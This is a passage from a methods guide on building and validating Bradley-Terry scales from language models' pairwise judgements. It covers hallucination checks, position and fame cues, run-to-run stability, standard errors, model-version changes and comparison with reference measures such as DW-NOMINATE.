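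## Testing for hallucinated judgements

Perfectly coherent answers can still be guesses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination and propose defining it as an unqualified statement that an expert would judge incoherent, false or unverified. A hallucinated judgement, in the sense used here, can be correct, since a model that knows nothing about two senators and picks one will be right about half the time.

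When a model writes about a person it has never come across, it often invents details that a reader can check. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this in *KGHaluBench* by asking for a 200-word overview that includes three particular facts. They first check whether the overview describes the right person or thing, and only then whether the facts are correct. A pairwise judgement has no similar details to check, because the answer is one of the two names in the question and either name is a well-formed answer.

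### The claim that the model does not hallucinate

In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu and colleagues claim that ChatGPT does not hallucinate when it compares senators. Their evidence is that the scores are stable between runs, and that the scales place senators sensibly and predict votes well.

The scores from separate runs correlated at 0.993 or higher, so the answers were not random. But the prompt gave each senator's party, and party alone can make scores very stable. Suppose there are 51 senators in each party and a model uses only party labels. It always names the Democrat as more liberal, and picks at random between two members of the same party. Each Democrat will win about 76 comparisons and each Republican about 25. The win counts from two such runs will correlate at 0.98.

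The actual correlations were higher than that, so ChatGPT must have followed some consistent rule within the parties too. It could still have guessed about several senators. If a model ranks 92 senators consistently but picks at random whenever it compares one of the other ten (five from each party) with a member of the same party, the senators' win counts in two runs will correlate at 0.997. These ten senators will end up near the middle of their parties, where they are unlikely to look out of place. Calculating the correlation separately for each party would expose a model that uses only party labels, because its correlation would fall to about zero. The correlation for the model that guesses about ten senators would still be 0.985.

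Sensible positions show that the scale is not entirely nonsense. However, readers can judge only the senators they know, and these are probably the ones the model has the most information about. A model could also produce a plausible scale by always naming the better-known senator. The researchers asked which of two Republicans was more conservative and which of two Democrats was more liberal, so this rule would put famous Republicans at the conservative end, famous Democrats at the liberal end, and obscure senators in between. Mitch McConnell, Chuck Grassley and Lindsey Graham do rank much further to the right on ChatGPT's scale than on NOMINATE. Their fame or their reputations might explain this, but the researchers did not test which.

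Predicting votes is better evidence, because random judgements would not predict them. But if the model guessed about only ten senators, the result of a test on all the senators together would barely change. Wu and colleagues accept that a model may know too little about some legislators. Their evidence supports the claim that the scale as a whole contains information, which is weaker than the claim that the model does not hallucinate.

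### Repeated sampling and its blind spot

Some of the best-known methods for detecting hallucinations rely on asking the same question several times. SelfCheckGPT (2023) looks for contradictions among the answers. The idea, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is that a model is more consistent about things it knows. Semantic entropy (2023) first groups answers that have the same meaning, such as "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025). It then calculates the entropy from the share of answers in each group. For a pairwise question, the groups are the two names and perhaps a tie, so a researcher who has calculated the entropy of repeated answers has already applied this method.

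*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer has a factual basis. This fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered each question in a standard set ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so semantic entropy could not flag them. More samples would not solve the problem because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend only on the model's own distribution of answers. If a model has learned that a senator opposes gun control when the senator supports it, its answers will be just as consistent as if the belief were correct.

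Pairwise questions also produce false alarms. A model may split its answers evenly between Manchin and Collins because it has no information about them, or because it has a great deal and rates them equally liberal, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

Rewording the question can reveal some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term *semantic illusion* for a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under at least one equivalent wording, and distinguishes these from errors that persist under every wording. When there are only two names to choose from, a persistent error produces the same wrong name every time, so comparing the model's own answers cannot detect it.

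### Nonsense and identical texts

Researchers can ask questions for which they know how a reliable model should respond. For example, if neither item has more of the quality being judged, the model should not consistently prefer one of them.

Li tested for hallucinated judgements with 100 paragraphs of invented words and 100 paragraphs of random English words. Six models had to choose the better paragraph in each pair. Their estimated error rates were between 20% and 50%. For real slogans, poems and abstracts, the rates were below 20%, except for Gemini on slogans and abstracts.

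When the paragraphs are nonsense, the estimated error rate should be near 50%. No paragraph is really better than another, so the rate measures how far the verdicts are from forming a consistent ranking. The verdicts contain no ranking at 50%, but a rate of 20% means the model is ranking nonsense fairly consistently and must be responding to something other than quality, such as the length of the paragraphs or the look of the words. Qwen, Gemini and Claude came closest to 50%, while Grok, DeepSeek and ChatGPT were further away.

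A rate near 50% can come from a preference for one position rather than from random choice. At Li's temperature of 0.1, models can't choose at random because they nearly always give their most probable answer. Qwen chose between the paragraphs of invented words almost entirely by position. This does little harm if the researcher asks about every pair in both orders, because the contradictory answers cancel. But a preference for certain words would remain after averaging and affect the scale.

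Models can have consistent preferences even between made-up things. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested which item five models preferred in pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, using both orders and 50 wordings. The larger number won 70–79% of the time, depending on the model, while the longer city name won less than 43% of the time. These answers are not hallucinations, because the models were asked only for their preferences. But a researcher could fit a reproducible scale to the choices between fictional cities, even though there is nothing to know about those cities.

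Nonsense is also easy to recognise, so a model that shows no consistent preference between two paragraphs of gibberish may still consistently prefer one of two competent essays on a subject it doesn't understand.

A researcher can also put the same text in both positions. The two copies have the same score, so any preference must come from position. If a model forced to choose picks the first copy in 40 of 50 trials, the order term $b$ in the Bradley-Terry model is about $\ln(40/10) = 1.4$. This test measures position bias for equal items, but it can't detect a preference for long texts or particular words, because the copies are identical.

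### Invented names

A researcher can test a model's judgements of senators by including invented names. Identical items don't work here, because a model would notice that it was comparing Susan Collins with herself. Pairs of invented senators from the same party are the most informative. If a model judges Ted Cruz more conservative than an invented Republican, it may be reasoning correctly that Cruz is more conservative than most Republicans. If it consistently judges one invented Republican more conservative than another, it can only be basing that judgement on their names.

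In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) included invented names in a pairwise test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 400 real people, tools and other named things, and 30 fictional ones, each with a short description such as a job and a field. The models had to say which of two they knew more about, that they knew both equally well, or that they recognised neither.

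In 684 pairs of one fictional name and one name known to the model, the models chose the fictional name once. When both names were fictional, they answered that they recognised neither in 95–100% of cases. They did less well with real names. Li and Shi had separately tested what each model could recall about each name. When only one of the two names was known to the model, it chose that name 63–74% of the time, chose the unknown name 9–14% of the time, and declined to choose 14–23% of the time.

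Li and Shi also fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to each model's answers. The scales correlated at 0.72–0.76 with the share of 36 models that could identify a name. Among the names a model could identify, its scale had almost no correlation with how well it described them (between −0.09 and 0.04). The models seem to have answered largely according to fame. The near-zero correlation is weak evidence, though, because it relies on a single description of each name, and some descriptions were harder to match to the reference answer than others.

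These results may not apply to political scales. Li and Shi asked the models directly about their knowledge and let them say they had none. A model that must say which of two invented senators is more liberal gets neither cue that it might lack the relevant knowledge.

Models may hallucinate more about items they half know than about invented ones. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about invented businesses and events in real places, one at a time. Models hallucinated more when the place was moderately well known than when it was obscure or famous. The suggested explanation is that a model recognises when it doesn't know an obscure place, and knows enough about a famous one to realise that the business doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, a model could reject every invented senator and still guess about a real one who was seldom in the news.

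In HalluLens, how often a model accepted a fictional name as real depended on which model had invented it. Names invented by Llama 3.1 405B, for example, were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama itself to reject. The benchmark therefore combines names from three models.

### Letting the model decline

The senators study did not offer ChatGPT an "unknown" option. Attia and Chudziak did offer one when they asked models to rate a single party's emphasis on an issue, and told the models to admit it if they were not confident. The models used the option very differently. The last two columns are shares of the answers that remain once the declined ones are removed:

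| Model | Declined | Exactly right | Wrong by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.2% | 45% | 6% |
| Cohere Command A | 15.3% | 26% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.5% | 29% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6% | 22% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | 28% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 26% | 44% |

Claude Sonnet answered a slightly smaller share of all questions correctly than most of the other models. But it rarely made a large error, which suggests that it mostly declined the questions it would have got wrong. It answered only about 33 questions, so the percentages are rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash never declined, and nearly half of its ratings were far from the correct level, so a low rate of declined answers doesn't show that a model knows its subject.

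Attia and Chudziak did not give models the option to decline when asking them to compare parties, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have declined. Models can also decline too often. In Li and Shi's experiment, models sometimes answered that they recognised neither name, even though they had correctly described one of them in the separate test.

If a model declines a comparison, the researcher should treat the answer as missing, not as a tie. If a model declined every comparison involving an obscure senator, counting these as ties would place the senator in the middle of the scale with a small standard error. Treating them as missing would correctly leave the senator without a score.

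### Choosing by fame and position

Even a model that has the relevant knowledge may not use it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* with ten kinds of numerical fact, including river lengths, city populations, building heights and the heat of chilli peppers. Using up to 1,000 items of each kind, they asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters which of two items had the higher or lower value. They also asked for each item's value separately, so they could compare a model's choice between two rivers, for example, with its own estimates of their lengths.

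The estimates put the items in the right order considerably more often than the direct choices did. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate estimates than some much larger models but made worse choices, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on three cues: which item came first, which was more popular (measured by page views), and which name was more closely associated with words such as "longest". Reliance on these cues is hard to detect because they often lead to the right answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that chooses it might be using either its fame or its height.

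To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers recorded four yes-or-no facts about each comparison:

- whether the item with the higher value was the more popular one
- whether it came first in the question
- whether its name was more closely associated with words for high values
- whether the model's own estimates put the two items in the right order

There are 16 combinations of answers. The researchers counted the comparisons in the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the others. In this balanced set, every cue points to the right answer exactly half the time, and knowing whether one cue is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. If a model's accuracy still varies with popularity, the other three features can't be the reason, although a feature the researchers did not measure might be.

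They measured the effect of each feature with a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{feature present})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{feature absent})}.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time when the larger item is more popular and 50% of the time when the larger item is less popular, the ratio of the two accuracies is 1.2. A feature with no effect on accuracy has a ratio of 1.

Item order was a stronger cue than popularity or word association for every model. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Accurate estimates mattered more in larger models, with ratios of around 1.5 for the largest. For most small and medium-sized models, order affected accuracy more than the correctness of the model's own estimates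 did.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's choices from the cues alone, using a simple statistical model (a logistic regression). For the smallest language models, this worked better than assuming that they would follow their own estimates. Comparing the two predictions with the actual choice also gives a rough diagnosis of each judgement:

| Choice fits the model's estimates | Choice fits the cues | Likely basis |
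|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | Yes | Cues |
| No | No | Unexplained |

The models' estimates or the cues explained all but a few choices. Choices that matched only the estimates were usually right, while those that matched only the cues were often wrong. Larger models relied more on their estimates when the two values were far apart, and more on cues when their estimates were inaccurate or varied with the wording. The smallest models barely showed this pattern. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose better because they use their knowledge when it is reliable, not because they always have more of it.

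Written reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. It raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models' choices by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their agreement with the separate estimates by about the same amount. In some of the reasoning that the researchers read, the model appeared to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice.

The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and current commercial models may rely on cues less. Ideology also has no recorded value, unlike the length of a river. But the experiment shows why the earlier checks can miss this kind of failure. Fame forms a consistent ranking, so a model that relies on it will give stable and transitive answers that don't depend on the order of the names.

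Fame is also harder to correct for than position. A senator's position in the question changes when the names are swapped, but a senator's fame does not, so the Bradley-Terry model includes it in the score. If a model tends to name the better-known senator whatever the question, reversing the question can separate the two. Let $s_i$ be how liberal the model judges senator $i$ to be, and $f_i$ the advantage that the senator gets from fame. The log-odds of naming $i$ rather than $j$ are

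$$\begin{aligned} \text{more liberal:} \quad & (s_i - s_j) + (f_i - f_j), \\ \text{more conservative:} \quad & -(s_i - s_j) + (f_i - f_j). \end{aligned}$$

Half the difference between the two lines is the effect of ideology, and half their sum is the effect of fame. Suppose a model picks Manchin over Collins 80% of the time when asked who is more liberal, and 40% of the time when asked who is more conservative. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the difference in ideology is 0.90 and Manchin's advantage from fame is 0.49. A researcher who asked only the first question would have estimated the difference in ideology as 1.39.

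This correction fails if the model associates fame with one end of the scale, such as the liberal end, because reversing the question then also reverses the effect of fame. To detect this, the researcher needs a reference measure of ideology and a set of pairs in which the better-known senator is the more liberal one exactly half the time, as in Lehmann and colleagues' set.

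## How stable the fitted scale is

Most people who use a scale put its scores into a graph or a regression without looking at the answers behind them, so they need to know how much the scores would change if somebody collected the answers again. Each score combines many answers, so a scale can be much more stable than the individual judgements it comes from.

### Correlations between full runs

In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, the senators study, the lowest correlation between scores from any two of the three runs was 0.997 for ideology, 0.993 for gun control and 0.996 for abortion rights.

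Even a correlation of 0.997 is compatible with a lot of inconsistency. Suppose the 102 senators are evenly spaced on a Bradley-Terry scale, each a third of a point from the next, and a model answers every pair once per run with the probabilities that the formula gives. The senators' win counts in two runs will then correlate at about 0.997. But when the model compares neighbours, it is almost tossing a coin:

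| Places apart | Chance of naming the higher senator | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 39% |
| 9 | 95% | 9% |
| 15 | 99% | 1% |

Overall, the two runs disagree on only about 5% of pairs, because few pairs are close together in the ranking (17% are within nine places of each other). But two neighbours in the middle of the ranking swap places between runs about 45% of the time. The typical senator moves one or two places, and a handful move five or more. A correlation of 0.997 therefore shows that the broad order is stable, but a second run could still reverse the order of Manchin and Collins.

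To make the fitted scale's stability easier to see, a researcher can report the median and largest change in rank between two runs, and name the items that moved most.

### How two parties inflate the correlation

As the last section's example of a model that uses only party labels showed, a wide gap between two groups also raises the correlation. Take two parties of equal size with the same internal spread. Let $r_w$ be the correlation between runs within each party, and $g$ the distance between the party averages, measured in within-party standard deviations. The correlation across all the senators is

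$$r = \frac{r_w + g^2/4}{1 + g^2/4}.$$

| Gap between parties ($g$) | Overall correlation if $r_w = 0.5$ | Overall correlation if $r_w = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

The formula can also give the within-party correlation from the overall one. For gun control, the overall correlation of 0.993 would mean a within-party correlation of 0.93 if the gap between the parties is 6, or 0.82 if it is 10. The senator scales were therefore probably fairly stable within the parties too, but less so than the overall correlations suggest, which is another reason to calculate the correlation separately for each party.

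Correlations with outside measures are inflated in the same way. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, one such correlation had an absolute value of 0.943 across the whole Senate, but 0.684 within one party and 0.570 within the other.

### Standard errors and quasi-standard errors

A researcher with only one run can estimate the uncertainty from the fit itself. The program reports a standard error for each score, which estimates how much the score would vary if the model answered the same questions afresh. Roughly,

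$$\text{SE}(s_i)^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the model compared items $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability that $i$ wins. An even contest adds 0.25 to the sum and a contest with a 95% favourite adds 0.05, so comparisons between close items reveal about five times as much about a score.

Ordinary standard errors have an awkward feature. The program fixes one item's score at zero and measures the others from it. The fixed item has no standard error, and everyone else's depends on which item it was. *Quasi-standard errors* avoid this. They give every item its own figure, chosen so that the uncertainty of any difference is approximately

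$$\text{SE}(s_i - s_j) \approx \sqrt{q_i^2 + q_j^2}.$$

For the three items in the first section, with ten answers per pair, the figures are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.38 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Standard error with B fixed | 0.67 | – | 0.61 |
| Standard error with C fixed | 0.75 | 0.61 | – |
| Quasi-standard error | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The difference between B and C is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.61, so its 95% interval includes zero and their order is uncertain. The difference between A and B is 1.38, and its interval (0.07 to 2.69) just excludes zero, even though the separate intervals for A and B overlap. Seeing two intervals overlap on a graph therefore does not mean that the items are indistinguishable. Wu published intervals of this kind for all 123 agencies.

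These calculations assume that the answers are independent. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a standard fitting program, acknowledges that this assumption is questionable for its main example, which ranks statistics journals by how often they cite one another. Citations within the same article are not really independent. A model's answers about one senator can also share an error. If the model has confused a senator with a more liberal namesake, all 101 comparisons involving that senator will be biased in the same direction, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

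### Resampling and splitting the answers

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by refitting the scale to many resampled versions of the data. For each version, the researcher draws pairs at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size. Some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. After perhaps 2,000 refits, the middle 95% of an item's scores form its interval. The same procedure gives an interval for its rank.

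How stable the scale appears depends on what the researcher resamples. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared people's rankings of political proposals in Chile, France and Brazil with rankings derived from language models. It resampled the participants 2,000 times and refitted both rankings each time. According to the paper, the resulting intervals cover uncertainty about which people took part, but not variation in what the models generate or differences between countries. Similarly, if every question used to build a scale of senators had the same prompt wording, resampling the pairs will not show how much the scale depends on that wording.

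A *split-half check* divides the answers into two halves, fits a scale to each and correlates the scores. Each scale uses only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full scale. The usual correction turns a correlation of $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.90 becomes about 0.95. Studies of human judges can put different people in each half, but with a single model, the model's factual errors affect both halves. Splitting by wording or by the order of the names is a stricter test than a random split, because each half has a different source of bias.

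*Separation reliability* needs no second scale. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error:

$$\text{separation reliability} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the fitted scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and every standard error is 0.5, the result is (4 − 0.25)/4 = 0.94. As with the correlation between runs, a wide gap between two parties raises it.

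The measure comes from educational research, where judges compare pupils' work in pairs. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) warns that the measure can be too high when an algorithm chooses the pairs during judging, when judges apply different standards, and perhaps when the true variance of the scores is below 1. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, an analysis of 101 datasets, concludes that the measure can be used in place of agreement between judges, provided researchers require a higher value than usual. That conclusion does not apply to a scale from one model, because the model's answers contain no information about how another judge would have decided.

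### Items that always win

As the first section explained, an item that wins every comparison has no finite score under ordinary maximum likelihood, but software may still print one. In an example about fights between lizards, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* reports a score of 36.7 for one lizard, with a standard error of about 39 million. Such a large standard error is the usual sign that an estimate is growing without limit.

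The senators study therefore used *bias-reduced* estimation, which keeps every score and standard error finite. *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, the program's manual, describes it as a penalty on the likelihood. With only two items, the penalty amounts to adding half a win to each side:

$$s_i - s_j = \ln \frac{w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}}{w_j + \tfrac{1}{2}},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the numbers of wins. An item that wins 3 comparisons out of 3 ends up 1.95 ahead, one that wins 10 out of 10 is 3.04 ahead, and one that wins 100 out of 100 is 5.30 ahead. The distance is finite, but it depends on how many questions the researcher asked. The gap between an unbeaten senator and the next one is therefore partly a product of the design, and a regression that uses the scores can give it too much weight.

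The correction matters little when there are many answers and plenty of upsets. In the journals example, the largest score moved only from −2.949 to −2.944. Another remedy is to penalise large scores, with the researcher choosing how strong the penalty is. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* used such a penalty, then refitted the scale with penalties ten times stronger and ten times weaker to check how much the strength mattered.

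### Copies of the same answer

Identical answers repeated at temperature 0 add no information, but they shrink the standard errors and inflate the measures of reliability. If a researcher runs the full set of pairs three times and gets the same answers each time, the correlation between runs is exactly 1, and a separation reliability of 0.80 rises to 0.93. Ten identical runs would raise it to 0.98.

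The remedy is to count each distinct question once. If the answers vary a little, the researcher can give each pair a total weight of one and split it between the two items in proportion to their wins. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole pairs, with all their repetitions, and a split-half check should keep the repetitions of a pair in the same half.

If a model is deterministic, the standard errors describe how closely its answers to different pairs follow a single scale, not how much those answers would change in a rerun. The formula treats each answer as a random draw, but the model would give the same answer every time.

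### Which pairs matter for the ranking

Overall flip rates may be a poor guide to the scale's quality if close pairs can keep flipping while the scale stays stable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes this argument in detail. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihoods of the two possible answers to a question differ by exactly the distance between the items. An upset is therefore unremarkable when the items are close but strong evidence of a mistake when they are far apart.

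The two kinds of error also affect the scores differently. Mistakes between neighbours tend to cancel, as in the earlier example of a poem in the middle of the ranking. But when a model confuses an item at the top with items at the bottom, the mistakes can only take wins away from the top item.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with the human choice on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs of items far apart in the human ranking, the worse its own ranking matched the human one.

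They then tested six small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays. Each model judged each pair in both orders. That gave 12 combinations of model and collection, for which they correlated several measures of consistency with the accuracy of the final ranking:

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
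|---|---|
| Same verdict after a swap, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same verdict after a swap, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Same verdict after a swap, most distant quarter | 0.90 |
| Share of intransitive triples | −0.61 |

Only the result for distant pairs was statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case, keeping its verdict on 22% of the school-text pairs when the two texts were swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69.

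Twelve points are enough to detect only strong relationships, so the other measures may still be somewhat useful (0.56 and −0.61 are not small). Both collections come from schools, and the finding applies only to recovering a broad order. A researcher who wants to know whether Manchin is to the left of Collins needs the close pairs to be right, as does anyone ranking a few leading chatbots.

Brocai and Becker used human ratings to measure the distance between texts, but for a quality that nobody has measured, a researcher would have to take the distances from the model's own scale. An item that the model has consistently misjudged would then be in the wrong place on that scale without producing any upsets.

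### Whether long rankings fail

Li, who estimated error rates from swapped pairs, argues that rankings from pairwise answers become less reliable as the number of items grows. In Li's scoring, the best of $N$ items should score $N - 1$, one point for each opponent it beats in both orders. If every verdict is wrong with probability $e$, it gets exactly that score only when all $2(N-1)$ verdicts are right, which has a probability of

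$$(1 - e)^{2(N-1)}.$$

This falls quickly as items are added, and Li shows that the same happens at every position in the ranking. Li concludes that such rankings are "NOT scalable".

The formula is correct, but an exactly correct score is a very strict standard. Under the same assumptions, it is easy to work out how far off the scores typically are. With an error rate of 5%:

| Items | Chance that the best item's score is exactly right | Typical error, in places | Correlation with the true order |
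|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.004% | 1.7 | 0.998 |

The typical error in an item's position grows with the square root of the number of items, while the length of the ranking grows in proportion to that number. Items in a longer ranking are therefore more places away from their correct positions, but the ranking as a whole is more accurate because each item has been compared with more of the other items. Li's conclusion holds if the exact position of every item matters, but not if the goal is a scale.

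Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in the agreement between runs. They measured it with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In simulated data with a coefficient of consistence of 0.5, $\tau$ rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to about 0.79 with 100.

They also had three small open models decide which of two people should have priority, using records of households seeking housing in St. Louis and of patients in an emergency department. The full lists had 325 to 698 entries, and the models judged 40% of the possible pairs. As the researchers included more entries, the rankings from separate runs agreed more closely, but the share of circular triads hardly changed.

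This improvement requires the number of comparisons to grow much faster than the list. If the model judges 40% of the pairs, an item is in about 12 comparisons in a list of 30 and about 279 in a list of 698. A longer list will not bring the same benefit if the number of comparisons per item stays fixed.

The models also ranked differently on stability and coherence. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistence on all four sets of records, while Qwen 2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four and the lowest coefficient on three. If a model's answers are coherent but its rankings change from run to run, Pokharel and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons before blaming the judgements.

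### How many comparisons a scale needs

Educational research gives widely varying advice on how many comparisons each item needs. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* finds that ten are generally enough. Earlier guidance ranged from 12 to 37, and *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41. The same study shows that adapting a rule of thumb from ordinary examinations would give 200 or even 400.

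The disagreement is partly about the goal. The recommendation of 41 comes from simulations with 20 to 100 items, which tested when the estimated variance of the scores and their confidence intervals become accurate. That takes more data than putting the items in roughly the right order. The recommended number also depends partly on how many items there are and on their true spread.

The senators study had 303 comparisons per senator, which is plenty by any of these standards. But most of them were between senators who are far apart on the scale, and such comparisons add little information. In the evenly spaced example at the start of this section, the 101 comparisons of a senator in the middle give as much information about that senator's score as 11 comparisons with senators who have the same score.

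Software can reduce the number of questions needed by concentrating on close pairs. Mercer's *pairwiseLLM* (2026), a program for scoring pupils' writing with language models, chooses each new pair according to the current ranking and its uncertainty, and stops when the scores meet a chosen standard. But separation reliability can be too high when an algorithm picks the pairs, so a study that uses this method should check the result with a second, independent run.

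A researcher can check whether a finished study had enough comparisons by discarding some of them and refitting the scale. Pokharel and colleagues did this in a simulation with 30 items. Rankings from two random selections of 20% of the pairs had a $\tau$ of about 0.55, which rose to 1 when both selections included every pair. They must agree perfectly at that point because both selections contain the same answers, so this test shows how quickly a ranking stabilizes as comparisons are added, but not how much a new run would differ.

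Dropping single answers shows whether a score depends on a few of them. In the three-item example, C beat A only once in ten answers. Dropping that answer increases the distance between A and C from 2.22 to 2.83, while dropping one of A's nine wins over C reduces it only to 2.16. A researcher can repeat this for every pair and list the answers whose removal changes a score the most. These will often be upsets between items far apart on the scale, so the researcher can read the model's full replies to check whether the extraction program made a mistake.

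If there are too many upsets to read, the Bradley-Terry model can allow for them. By default, *pairwiseLLM* estimates the position bias and a *lapse rate*, the share of answers that the language model gives at random. A rare upset between items far apart on the scale then counts as a probable lapse and pulls their scores together less.

### Changes between model versions

All of these checks assume that the model stays the same. A new model can produce a noticeably different scale. Di Leo and colleagues built a party scale from GPT-3.5, using the most common of seven answers to each question. Its correlation with expert placements averaged 0.772 over eight election years. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, the JEV system reached 0.877 with a single answer per question. Using seven answers reduced the random variation in the older model's scale but did not make up for its other errors.

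The model behind a name can also change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the versioning problem. It cites a test of recognising prime numbers in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies do not always announce such changes. They may also alter the hidden instructions or filters around a model, which affects the answers even if the model itself stays the same.

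Companies eventually withdraw old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat a study that used them. An earlier political science study scored federal agencies with GPT-4, but Wu considers its findings impossible to reproduce because the version is unknown and may no longer exist.

Wu instead used three *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that define them. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, and a downloaded copy does not change. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers record where and when they downloaded the model, keep a copy if the licence allows, and publish their code and hardware details, since these can still affect the answers. For a closed model, they suggest reporting the approximate version and the date of the run. Readers can then tell when not to expect the same results, though this doesn't make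 the study repeatable.

A researcher who has to use a closed model can prepare for its replacement by asking it twice about the same few hundred pairs, some close and some distant, while it is still available. The disagreement between the two runs shows how much change to expect from chance. When a new version appears, the researcher asks it the same questions, and any disagreement with the earlier answers beyond that level comes from the change of version.

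## Comparing the scale with known measures

A stable scale may still measure something other than ideology, so researchers also compare it with *reference measures*, which are existing measures of the same trait made without the model. ChatGPT's scale of senators agrees closely with several of them, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures were in ChatGPT's training data, so the model may have reproduced them.

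A scale copied from existing scores can carry over their problems. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, studied how often House members vote against their own party. They measured ideology with scores calculated from votes, and then with a consensus of scores from votes, donations and campaign websites. The estimated effect of ideology on disloyalty was 8% larger for Democrats and 29% larger for Republicans when the scores came from votes alone, because votes were then used to measure both ideology and disloyalty. A researcher might use a language model to avoid this problem, but it would remain if the model had copied the vote-based scores.

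### Three reference measures for senators

*DW-NOMINATE*, the most widely used version of NOMINATE, places legislators by their recorded votes. It assumes that each legislator and each of the two alternatives in a vote has a position, and that a legislator usually votes for the nearer alternative. The program finds the positions that make the actual votes most probable. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and a second dimension changes meaning over time. According to Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, the estimated positions correctly classify 86.1% of individual votes in the Senate.

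The second measure records how liberal or conservative political activists think the senators are. Hopkins and Noel (2022), in *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"*, used 9,030 pairwise comparisons from three surveys in 2016. The activists saw two names and said which politician was more liberal or more conservative, or that they did not know one of them. Hopkins and Noel then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, so their method is nearly the same as the one used with ChatGPT.

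Activists' perceptions of legislators differ from voting records. In an article for YouGov, which ran the surveys, the researchers report that activists in 2021 saw Mitt Romney, Pat Toomey and Ben Sasse as fairly liberal Republicans. All three had conservative voting records but had opposed Donald Trump. *Has Donald Trump changed the perceived meaning of "conservative"?*, an April 2026 conference paper, also finds that Trump influences which legislators people see as conservative, though the evidence is mixed on whether people's definition of the word has changed.

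*CFscores*, the third measure, are based on campaign donations. Assuming that people give money to candidates whose politics resemble their own, candidates who share many donors get similar scores. Bonica, the political scientist who created CFscores, argues that donation records allow accurate comparisons within a party. Meisels and colleagues found little support for this among House Democrats, for whom the correlation between CFscores and NOMINATE was only 0.017. A model's scale therefore cannot closely match every reference measure within a party, and a low correlation with one of them does not necessarily mean that the model's scale is wrong.

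### Correlations with the reference measures

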